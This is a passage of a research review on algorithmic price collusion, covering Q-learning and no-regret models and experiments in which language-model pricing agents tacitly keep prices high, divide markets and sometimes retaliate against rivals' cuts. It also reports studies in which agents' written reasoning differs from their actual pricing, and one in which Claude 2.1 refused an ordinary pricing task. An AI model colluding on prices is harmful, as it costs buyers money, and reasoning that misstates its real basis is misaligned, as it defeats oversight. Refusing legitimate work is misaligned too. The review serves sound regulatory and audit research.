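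That conclusion assumes that each firm tunes its program against its rival's. But sellers who accept the same product's default settings could end up with matching programs without any agreement. Carissimo and colleagues themselves observe that online platforms increasingly supply pricing algorithms to their sellers.

### Programs that experiment in step

Identical programs can also keep prices high without punishment. Hansen, Misra and Pai showed this in 2021 for programs that explore without randomness. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, explain that two such programs always try the same price at the same time, so neither sees what undercutting would earn. In the two-price market, each would see only that the high price earns 0.3375 and the low one 0.2229, and would settle on the high price.

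The match doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that, whichever price a program charges, its rival charges the same one a fraction m of the time. The average profits are

high price: 0.3375m + 0.1180(1 − m)

low price: 0.2229m + 0.3679(1 − m)

and the high price looks better whenever m is above about 0.69. If the rival picks between the two prices by tossing a coin, m is 0.5 and the low price looks better, as it should.

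Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show that programs can become synchronized even when each experiments independently, which they call spontaneous coupling. Suppose two programs have a learning rate of 0.2, no memory and no concern for the future. Both have been charging the high price, and both value it at 0.3375 and the low price at 0.300. In period 1, seller 1 happens to try the low price.

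| Period | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's new estimates (high, low) | Seller 2's new estimates (high, low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | high | 0.338, 0.314 | 0.294, 0.300 |
| 2 | high | low | 0.294, 0.314 | 0.294, 0.314 |
| 3 | low | low | 0.294, 0.295 | 0.294, 0.295 |
| 4 | low | low | 0.294, 0.281 | 0.294, 0.281 |
| 5 | high | high | 0.302, 0.281 | 0.302, 0.281 |

Someone watching the prices would see a cut, a short price war and a return to the high price. Neither program remembers past prices, so neither can be punishing the other. Their estimates for the low price fell together while both were charging it, and their estimates for the high price didn't change because neither was using it. Lambin similarly argues that in the original headphone simulations, simultaneous experiments and slow learning cause both the high prices and the apparent punishment, and that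 the punishment isn't what keeps prices high.

An experimenter can separate the two cases by switching off learning before forcing the price cut. The programs in the table would then return to the high price in period 2, while programs that had learned win-stay, lose-shift would still charge the low price before returning to it.

Spontaneous coupling is also fragile. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) explains that the phases of high prices vanish once the programs explore beyond a threshold that depends on the payoffs. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) checked Banchio and Mantegazza's theory against simulations. The theory matched the simulations well at their baseline settings, a learning rate of 0.05 and an exploration rate of 0.1, but less well elsewhere, because it assumes a vanishingly small learning rate.

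Programs that estimate a demand curve can make a related mistake if they leave out rivals' prices. In an example from Wu and Zeevi, each seller's expected sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price, and production costs nothing. If the two prices always move together, a seller that ignores its rival estimates its sales as 2.5 − 0.6p, where p is its own price, so shoppers seem less sensitive to price than they are. The most profitable price on that curve is 2.08, which is also the joint-monopoly price. If the prices vary independently, each seller correctly estimates how its own price affects its sales, and both end up at the competitive price of 1.56.

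Prices can settle anywhere between those two levels if experimentation fades, but Wu and Zeevi find that sellers then have a reason to experiment more. A seller that varies its price much more than its rivals learns its best price, while the rivals keep losing revenue. If every seller responds by experimenting constantly, prices become competitive, but the sellers keep losing revenue to the experiments. A seller can avoid that loss by taking its rivals' prices into account.

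### Commitment without threats

A seller that installs a pricing program commits itself, at least for a while, to a way of responding to its rivals. Brown and MacKay (2023) studied sellers that change their prices at different speeds. According to Carissimo and colleagues' summary, these differences in speed can raise prices, make mergers more harmful to customers and lead sellers to charge different prices.

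Suppose one headphone seller sets its price once a week and the other resets its price every hour. The fast seller always charges whatever earns it the most against the slow seller's current price. The slow seller has less to gain from a low price, because the fast seller would soon lower its own. The slow seller's best choice is about 1.64, and the fast seller responds with 1.55. The slow seller earns 0.237 and the fast seller earns 0.295, both more than the competitive 0.223, and the collusion index is about 0.38. The fast seller never gives up profit to punish its rival. If the slow seller could also change its price every hour, it would cut to 1.50, and both prices would slide back towards 1.47.

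Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices can arise even when one seller doesn't respond to its rival. In the simplest version of their model, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and shoppers always buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. The joint-monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to zero, though its exact value depends on how finely the price list is divided. The theorem also holds with a form of logit demand in which total sales are fixed, if shoppers are sensitive enough to price differences.

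The theorem assumes that one seller, the learner, uses a "no-regret" program. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned by changing its past prices according to a fixed rule, if its rival's prices had stayed the same. Here the rule is to charge a single price throughout, and "no regret" means that the average gain from doing so shrinks to zero over time. The other seller, the optimiser, can use any method that earns at least as much as picking prices at random.

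The proof begins with an optimiser that picks its prices at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2. A no-regret learner must therefore charge close to 1/2 nearly all the time. The optimiser sells whenever its price is below 1/2, so it earns 1/8 on average, while the learner earns 1/4. Shoppers pay 3/8 on average, whereas competition would bring the price close to zero.

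If the optimiser uses some better method and earns an average of c, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of periods. The learner could then have earned at least c²/8, allowing for ties, by charging c/2 throughout. Because the learner has no regret, it must earn roughly that much or more, so both sellers profit from the high prices.

These guaranteed amounts are small, but the optimiser can earn much more by choosing its random prices carefully. Suppose its price is above p with probability v/p, for every p between v and 1. The learner then earns v at any price in that range, so a tiny change in the probabilities makes it prefer a price just below 1. The optimiser undercuts that price most of the time and earns v × ln(1/v), which is highest when v is 1/e, or about 0.37. At that value, each seller earns about 0.37 and shoppers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues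 found the same figures numerically for lists of up to 200 prices.

The optimiser makes no threats, because its prices don't depend on anything the learner does. But it does pass up a short-term gain. When the learner charges almost 1, the optimiser could earn almost 1 in the next period by charging slightly less, though it would lose this advantage once the learner adapted.

With a stricter kind of no-regret program, neither seller can gain by switching to another algorithm. The test for this kind, called swap regret or calibrated regret, compares what the seller earned each time it charged a given price with what it would have earned by charging some other price on all those occasions, and repeats this for every price. Against a learner that passes, the optimiser can do no better than choose its prices with fixed probabilities, and the learner is already doing as well as it can against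 fixed probabilities.

If both sellers passed the test, prices would fall to the competitive level. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) concludes that an audit of both sellers' regret would catch the optimiser but not the learner, although the learner also profits from the high prices. Hartline declines to call this result collusion, but that is only a dispute about the word.

### Two sellers with one adviser

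Sellers that use the same language model may receive similar price recommendations even if their programs never learn from each other. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse a market in which both sellers rely on one pre-trained model. They describe the model with two parameters: propensity, its internal bias towards recommending a high price, and output fidelity, how closely its recommendations follow that bias. Retraining changes the propensity over time.

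Cao and Hu find that prices always become competitive in the long run if fidelity is below a critical level. Above that level, both competitive and collusive pricing are stable, and the model's initial propensity determines which one the market reaches. In the collusive case, the model still occasionally recommends a low price, which would give the sellers plausible deniability. With perfect fidelity, the market reaches full collusion from any initial propensity except the extremes.

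A simplified version using the two-price market shows where the threshold comes from. In each period the model favours the high price with a probability equal to its propensity. Each seller's recommendation matches the favoured price with a probability equal to the fidelity, and is otherwise the other price. Suppose retraining raises the propensity when high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, and lowers it when they have earned less. At a fidelity of 75 percent, low recommendations earn more whatever the propensity, so the propensity keeps falling. At 90 percent, high recommendations earn more as long as the propensity is between about 13 and 95 percent. A model that starts at 10 percent therefore falls to competitive pricing, while one that starts at 20 percent rises towards 95 percent.

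The high price looks good because the two sellers tend to charge it at the same time, as with programs that experiment in step. Cao and Hu point out that configuring a model to give robust and reproducible answers increases fidelity, so a firm can easily do this without meaning to influence prices. Once the model leans towards collusion, retraining it less often on larger batches of data also makes collusion more stable, because larger batches average out the chance fluctuations that might otherwise return the market to competition.

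### What each cause predicts

An auditor who knows only that prices are high can narrow down the cause by forcing a price cut, giving the programs more training or replacing one of them. The predictions below follow from the models and simulations above. Those for the forced cut assume that the auditor has switched off the programs' learning.

| Cause | After a forced price cut | With more training | With a new rival | Where an audit should look |
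|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | The rival cuts its price, then both return | Prices stay high, and punishment may become more common | Prices fall, but can recover as the programs adapt | Responses to cuts forced on each seller in turn |
| Too little exploration | No consistent retaliation | Prices fall if the program tries more prices or learns what untried ones would earn | Prices fall if the rival explores better | Whether the seller could have earned more by undercutting |
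| Experiments in step | No retaliation | Prices fall if the programs explore more and independently | Prices fall if the rival explores differently | The timing of both sellers' experiments |
| Different repricing speeds | The fast seller follows at once, and only as far as is profitable | No change | Depends on how fast the rival reprices | How often each seller changes its price |
| A learner facing fixed random prices | The optimiser doesn't react | Prices stay high | Prices fall if both sellers pass the swap-regret test | Both sellers' regret |
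| A shared model | No retaliation | Retraining can entrench high prices | Prices fall if the rival uses an independent model | Who supplies the recommendations, and how often they match |

Extra training is the riskiest of the three. It should lower prices if the programs have explored too little, but it could also strengthen punishment or entrench a shared model's tendency to set high prices. A regulator that required longer training without knowing the cause could make the problem worse. Forcing a price cut is safer, but it would miss every cause in the table that doesn't involve retaliation, and an auditor who left learning switched on could mistake spontaneous coupling for punishment.

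## Experiments with language-model pricing agents

Language-model agents can set plausible prices without the long training that Q-learning programs need. Fish and colleagues tested whether these agents also reach high prices when their only goal is to make money.

They used the headphone market from the Q-learning simulations, so the competitive price is again 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price 1.93. They did their main runs in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, now several generations old. In February 2026 they repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.2.

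### What the agents see

The researchers first tested five models on an easier task, setting prices for a seller with no rival, because a model that failed at this would be of little use in a market with two sellers. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, and it did so within 100 periods. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, saying in one that its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

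In the two-seller market, each agent works from the prompt described earlier, with up to 100 periods of market history and two files of its own notes, one for plans and one for insights. In the market without a rival, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files after every period.

The price ceiling in the prompt is 2.34 times the joint-monopoly price, far too high to hold prices down. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the rival is a program or that it uses the same model, and the agents can communicate only through their prices. Because a language model might treat $1.80 differently from $18, the researchers multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 and converted the results back afterwards.

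They ran this market 42 times for 300 periods and compared average prices over the last 50.

### Two ways of asking for profit

Half of the runs used one version of the opening instructions, the profit wording, and half used another, the undercutting wording. Both versions make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit wording adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording instead suggests trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and includes the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

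Prices ended up above the competitive level under both wordings. With the undercutting wording, they averaged 1.69, and each seller earned about 0.286 a period in the units used earlier, which makes the collusion index about 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, exceeding the joint-monopoly price in some runs, and the sellers' combined profit was close to the maximum.

Fish and colleagues tested whether the undercutting wording had its effect by teaching the agents something about demand. They asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. Agents with either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the undercutting wording gave them no new information.

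The wording changed what the agents wrote. The researchers split all the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and sorted them by meaning into 20 groups. Sentences about continuing to undercut the competitor came disproportionately from agents with the undercutting wording. Agents with the profit wording wrote more about staying within a range of prices that had been profitable. A plausible reading is that a warning against undermining profits makes every price cut look risky, so the agent tries fewer of them. If so, part of the effect resembles what happens with Q-learning programs that stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable.

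A shopkeeper choosing between these two wordings would have no reason to think one of them leads to near-monopoly prices. Asking the model wouldn't help either, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

Wording also mattered in other studies. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the 42 runs with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again led to higher prices. Of the runs with that wording, 76 percent ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was slightly below the competitive one, so GPT-4's tendency to overcharge regardless of wording doesn't extend to every model. In a similar market, *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) found that running the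 simulation in Portuguese instead of English also affected the outcome.

### Newer models and altered markets

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, running the profit wording 21 times. The average price was 1.79, which would give a collusion index of about 0.89 if both sellers charged exactly that. Prices were still above the competitive level after two years of progress in reasoning. *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up project, adapts the experiment to other models but runs it on a smaller scale because long runs with several agents are expensive. It presents the results as preliminary.

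A Q-learning program's table fits one market, and a change in that market can make its entries wrong. A language-model agent only needs to read a new prompt, which made it easy for Fish and colleagues to vary the setting with GPT-4:

| Change | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demand varies at random from period to period | 42 | Prices stayed above the competitive level, and were again higher with the profit wording |
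| One seller has a better product | 24 | Both sellers charged more than their competitive prices, and the better product cost more |
| One agent has the profit wording, the other the undercutting wording | 21 | Both charged more than the competitive price, and the undercutting agent earned more |
| The undercutting wording also tells agents to prefer earlier profits | 12 | The average price was 1.685, against 1.689 without the change |

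When agents with the two different wordings competed against each other, the agent with the profit wording charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but still more than its rival. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the test doesn't cover sellers that use different models. Later experiments cover that case, as well as larger numbers of sellers.

The result for earlier profits may be consistent with the finding that Q-learning programs stopped colluding when they gave the future too little weight, because the instruction only told agents that profit now is better than profit later. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would agree with that, as would one with a factor of 0.35, but only the second is too impatient for Harrington's strategy to sustain the monopoly price. The instruction may also have backfired, since one set of plans written under it was 1.7 times as likely to discuss price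 wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model focus on it.

They also put GPT-4 into the first-price auction in which Banchio and Skrzypacz had tested Q-learning bidders. When the prompt reminded agents that higher bids win more often, they bid roughly what the item was worth and earned 0.6 percent of its value on average. When it instead reminded them that lower bids mean lower payments when they win, they often bid well below the item's value and earned 11.5 percent. If each of two bidders earns 11.5 percent, the seller receives about 77 percent of the item's value, far more than the 24 percent in the Q-learning simulation. However, the language-model bidders could see what bid would have won, and the Q-learners competed when they had that information.

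These results came quickly enough to remove one of the main reasons for doubting that pricing programs could collude in practice. If prices change every five minutes, 300 periods last 25 hours, while a typical pair of Q-learning programs in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues would take about eight years to settle. The argument by den Boer and colleagues that a program earns most of its discounted profit before it has learned anything is much weaker for a model that prices sensibly within 100 periods.

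### Worries about price wars

A language model does not store its strategy in a table that researchers can read, so Fish and colleagues examined the plans that the agents wrote.

They first picked out every sentence containing "price war" or "pricing war", 239 in all. Some of these might have been plans to start one, so they used a program that converts each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. They also converted a few example sentences, such as "Avoid a price war" and "Start a price war", and measured which kind each of the 239 was closer to. The examples about avoiding a price war were the closer match for 221 of them. About 60 percent of those 221 came from agents with the profit wording, although these agents had written slightly less than half of all the sentences.

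This is only a correlation. The profit wording might raise prices for some other reason and also happen to make the model write about price wars. The researchers therefore devised a test that they call implantation:

1. They chose three typical sentences about avoiding price wars from the agents' own plans.
2. They reset a finished run to the start of an early period, somewhere between period 2 and period 13.
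3. They replaced one agent's plans with one of the three sentences and left the market history as it was.
4. They had the model choose a price again, and compared it with the price in the original run.

Doing this for three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods gives 3,024 observations. On average, the implanted sentence raised the price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, which is the difference between the joint-monopoly price and the cost of a unit. In the headphone market, this is a price increase of between 0.04 and 0.05.

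Implanting a sentence deleted the agent's existing plans, and the researchers also emptied the insights file so that nothing in it would contradict the new plan. The agent might therefore have charged more because it had lost its notes. A second round of implants makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. It erased the same notes but used four sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. Losing the notes can't explain both a rise in the first test and a fall in the second. The fall was twice as large for agents with the profit wording as for agents with the undercutting wording, perhaps because the second group was already inclined to undercut.

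This test can't be run on people, because a researcher can't rewrite a manager's plans and then repeat the same decision to see whether the price changes. Fish and colleagues do compare their results with research by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with strong cognitive skills favour keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut more and earn less.

Implanting a sentence that expresses worry about price wars can raise a price, but the effect is small compared with the overcharge. Even with the undercutting wording, prices averaged 0.22 above the competitive level, about five times the effect of an implanted sentence. Explicit worries were also rare, with fewer than one in a hundred of the 25,200 sets of plans from the 42 runs mentioning a price war. However, an agent can be wary of cutting prices without mentioning price wars, and a cautious choice early in a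 run may affect prices long afterwards. The evidence supports the paper's modest claim that such worries contribute to high prices, but other causes may have larger effects.

### Responses to a rival's price

The researchers also looked for rewards and punishments in the prices themselves. They used periods 101 to 300 to estimate how an agent's price depends on the two prices charged just before:

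price now = baseline + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

A positive δ means the agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less, and more after its rival has charged more. A positive γ means the change fades gradually. Garra estimated the same equation for DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Model and wording | γ (own last price) | δ (rival's last price) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit | 0.48 | 0.10 |
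| GPT-4, undercutting | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting | 0.83 | 0.17 |

When a rival lowers its price by 0.10 for one period, a GPT-4 agent with the profit wording lowers its own price by about 0.010 in the next period, 0.005 in the one after and 0.002 in the one after that. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, and note that the response is stronger under the wording that led to higher prices. With DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, the agents that responded more to their rivals charged lower prices.

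The average response is also too weak to deter price cuts. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single period, it gains about 0.028 in profit. The rival's average response would then cost it about 0.011 in total, so the cut would still be profitable. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners responded to a cut of only 0.04 by lowering their prices by about 0.24. However, the regression averages over every movement in the rival's price, so it could miss a strong response to a large cut.

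Even a strong response to a rival's price cut would not necessarily be a punishment, because a seller that cares only about today's profit should also lower its price somewhat. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a seller in this market would lower its own price by 29 to 44 percent of the rival's cut, which is more than GPT-4's coefficients imply. They also found a positive δ of 0.21 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, when it was instructed to consider only the current period and so had no reason to discipline a rival.

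Tran and Yu tested for punishment more directly by forcing price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues had done. They copied a running market, made one agent in the copy cut its price by 10 percent, and compared the rival's next price in the copy and the original. With the prompts from Fish and colleagues, GPT-5.2 matched the whole cut, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched 37 percent of it. It did not do this when told to consider only the current period.

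This is better evidence of retaliation than the regression, but retaliation did not reliably bring the sellers high profits. Only two of Tran and Yu's eight sessions with GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance. Their sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices were still falling at period 100 in two of Tran and Yu's sessions, so longer sessions might have ended differently.

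### Prior knowledge, simple markets and written reasoning

GPT-4's training text probably included economics textbooks, and perhaps the 2020 paper from which the experiment took its market. An agent that recognised the exercise might charge a high price because the literature reports high prices. The prompts contain few clues to the exercise, and without the demand formula the agent has to find profitable prices by trial and error. Fish and colleagues still think it plausible that documents about antitrust influence how models set prices. They argue that this would make their findings more worrying, since each new paper or court case about algorithmic collusion may end up in the training data of later models.

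That argument holds if models behave in real shops as they do in the experiment. A model that overcharges because the experiment resembles a textbook problem might act differently in a market that doesn't. Implantation can't show whether a model is repeating the literature or working out its own strategy, because a sentence about price wars could sway it in either case. Markets with unfamiliar demand would be a better test. Random demand and unequal products are only small steps in that direction.

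The implantation test also doesn't show whether the results carry over to more complicated markets. In the main experiment, two sellers with one product each face constant costs and see each other's exact prices, and no owner steps in to change a price. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much of what real sellers deal with. Field data can't yet settle the question, because firms have only recently begun to use language models for pricing and there are few public observations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) relies on theory and laboratory experiments for this reason.

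Changing the agents' written plans by implantation changed the next price in the direction a human reader would expect, which is evidence that the plans affect pricing. But an implanted sentence works much like an instruction from the owner, which a model can be expected to follow. The test therefore doesn't establish that the explanation a model writes before choosing a price is the real reason for that price. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated, while GPT-5.2 wrote about them in 46 percent and did retaliate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nine models with their pricing and likewise found that the two can differ, which makes it harder to detect collusion by reading what agents write.

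## What strengthens or weakens collusion among language-model agents

Most experiments described so far paired an agent with a copy of itself that had the same goal and the same information. Researchers have varied these conditions to see which keep prices high. They have also tried to bring prices down with instructions, fines and extra competitors.

### Changing one condition at a time

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan put agents in the headphone market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods otherwise.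 They ran each condition 10 times.

| Sellers | Periods until the run ended | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent and a trained Q-learner that no longer learns | 1,000 | 1.51* | 2% |
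| One patient agent and a trained Q-learner that keeps learning | 1,000 | 1.58* | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1,000 | 1.51* | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one on a 14-billion-parameter model | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |

*Prices never came close enough together to end the run, so this is the lowest price in the last period, averaged over runs.

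Harrington's strategy works only if every seller is patient enough, so one short-sighted seller should bring the price down to 1.47, but the price fell only about halfway. The remaining excess over 1.47 may not have been collusion, because a patient seller whose rival always charges whatever price is best in the short term is in the same position as the slow headphone seller described earlier, which did best by charging 1.64 while its faster rival charged 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60.

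They also work out how missing information should matter. Suppose a seller notices its rival's price cut only with probability ρ, and otherwise keeps charging the high price. Undercutting the joint-monopoly price gains 0.074 once, and each later period of competition costs 0.115, so keeping the high price pays if

δ ≥ 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.115ρ)

The minimum discount factor at which a seller would keep to the high price is 0.39 when the rival notices every price cut and 0.87 when it notices one in ten. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep to the high price unless the chance of being noticed fell below about 3 percent.

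The agent with less data could have inferred its rival's price cuts from drops in its own sales. The Q-learners of Calzolari and colleagues kept prices high with this kind of indirect evidence. The language-model agent instead settled on a price of 1.60, and its better-informed rival charged 1.55 to take some of its customers. Prices may therefore have been lower because the agent used its data poorly, and a more capable agent might use it better.

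The percentages for larger markets understate the overcharge because they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. Each additional seller lowers the competitive price, which by the same demand formula is 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, three agents overcharged by 46 percent, four by 23 percent and five by at least 15 percent. The three agents charged 2.00, exactly the joint-monopoly price for three sellers. Collusion weakened with more than three agents, since a cartel of four could have overcharged by 54 percent, but even five agents priced above the competitive level.

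Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices against Q-learners to incompatible signals, with the Q-learner unable to interpret the language model's attempts to establish a stable price. Unfamiliarity may also be a cause, because each Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner before being paired with the language model. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also lost most of their collusive profit when paired with new partners, and took far longer than 1,000 periods to recover. A fairer test would let the Q-learner train against the language model first, but that would be slow, because a single run of 1,000 periods already took two to three days.

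### Four models in one market

Giving one seller a smaller model barely lowered the price, but both models belonged to the same family. Lee tested models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. With four sellers in each market, the competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price was 2.05. The prompt asked for long-run profit and did not mention undercutting. Agents saw the last 20 periods and could leave themselves a plan and an insight, each up to 40 words. Lee ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run, and measured the last 50 periods.

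| Sellers | Collusion index | Average of the same models' single-model markets | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
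| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit a cartel could have made, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none of it, but they weren't competing, since prices in 14 of their 20 runs drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2. At a price of 3.00, about 93 percent of shoppers buy nothing, and each seller earns 0.034, less than half the competitive profit of 0.082. Shoppers were also worse off on average than under a cartel. The agents' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had last changed its own. Four of the Gemini runs failed in a similar way, with prices staying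 at the 3.00 that every Gemini agent charged in the first period.

Opening prices help explain the results in mixed markets. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude always at 2.50. Both cut their prices quickly during the first 30 periods and then nearly stopped changing them, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. GPT kept adjusting its prices, which led the other sellers to keep adjusting theirs. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them.

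The seller that kept the price up usually earned less than its followers. When Gemini and DeepSeek competed, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and earned about 0.152 a period, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and earned 0.186. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that raised the price would find one that gained relatively little from doing so. The price leader doesn't always earn less, however. When Keppo and colleagues paired the larger and smaller DeepSeek models, the larger one held a steady price until the smaller one followed, then lowered its price to 1.75 while its rival stayed near 1.80. At those prices the larger model earns 0.343 and the smaller one 0.300.

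Punishment seems to have played little part in keeping prices high in Lee's markets. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while three others stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so a firm running a simple undercutting program might have done very well there.

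All four models were the cheapest their companies offered, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available, so the ranking is weak evidence about the same companies' stronger models. For example, GPT-5 nano priced itself out of the market, but GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort charged an average of 1.79 in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues, close to the most profitable price.

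### Dividing the market instead of raising the price

Sellers of several products can also avoid competing by each taking a different one. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two firms that could both make products A and B. Each firm chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and each product's price was 100 minus half the firms' combined output of that product. Firm 1 could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. The agents played for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. They saw the last 15 rounds but could not send messages.

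In a run with GPT-4.1 that the paper presents in detail, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. The buyers' surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73 percent of its competitive level. Neither firm went back to making the product it had given up, although this would have been profitable in the short run. For example, if the rival makes 60 units of A, a firm with a cost of 50 can earn 200 in that round by making 20 units.

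Several other language models also divided the market, but Lin and colleagues report that only a few of them restricted output enough to hurt buyers. Solving the economic model shows how firms can do the first without the second. In the last column, each firm makes about 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, an allocation that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later reported often appeared in these experiments.

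| | Competition | Complete division at the monopoly price | Division with 80 and 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Larger seller's share of each product | 64% | 100% | 94% |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,438 |
| Buyers' surplus compared with competition | 100% | 67% | 134% |

In the last case, each product has almost only one seller, yet buyers pay less than they would under competition and the firms gain nothing. A regulator would see near-monopoly in the market shares but nothing wrong in the prices. Some specialisation is efficient here, because each firm can make one of the products at a lower cost. A run with costs of 49 and 50 is more telling, because the firms still divided the market when they had almost no cost reason to specialise.

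The prompt may have encouraged this by stating that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if that brought more profit. A firm following that advice could leave a market because it was losing money there, without expecting anything in return. In some of their notes, agents mention possible retaliation or wonder whether the rival is trying to split the market. But Lin and colleagues didn't force a firm back into its rival's market to see what the rival would do.

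### Does a mix of models protect buyers?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, and suggest that regulators encourage firms to use a variety of algorithms. However, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found slightly more market division when the models differed. It ran Lin's market with identical and mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), market division averaged about 3.0 for identical pairs and 3.2 for mixed pairs. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets had a lower average collusion index than single-model markets (0.31 compared with 0.40), but the difference could be due to chance.

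Much of the conflict arises because the studies varied different things. In Keppo and colleagues' study, prices fell when sellers were given a different goal, different information or an entirely different kind of program. Their only test of two different language models paired a larger and a smaller DeepSeek model, and the price stayed 21 percent above the competitive level. None of the three studies therefore shows that buying models from different AI companies is enough to make sellers compete.

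Lee's market with one seller per model is the best evidence that giving each seller a different model might weaken collusion. Half of those runs ended near the competitive price, and shoppers kept almost all of the surplus they would have had under competition. In the two-and-two markets, every seller still faced one copy of itself. But the low prices could also be due to GPT, which destabilized every market it entered, or to there being only one Gemini seller to raise the price. Lee didn't run a market with Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek but no GPT, which would help separate these explanations. The result also passes only one of Lee's two statistical tests after correction for the number of mixtures tried.

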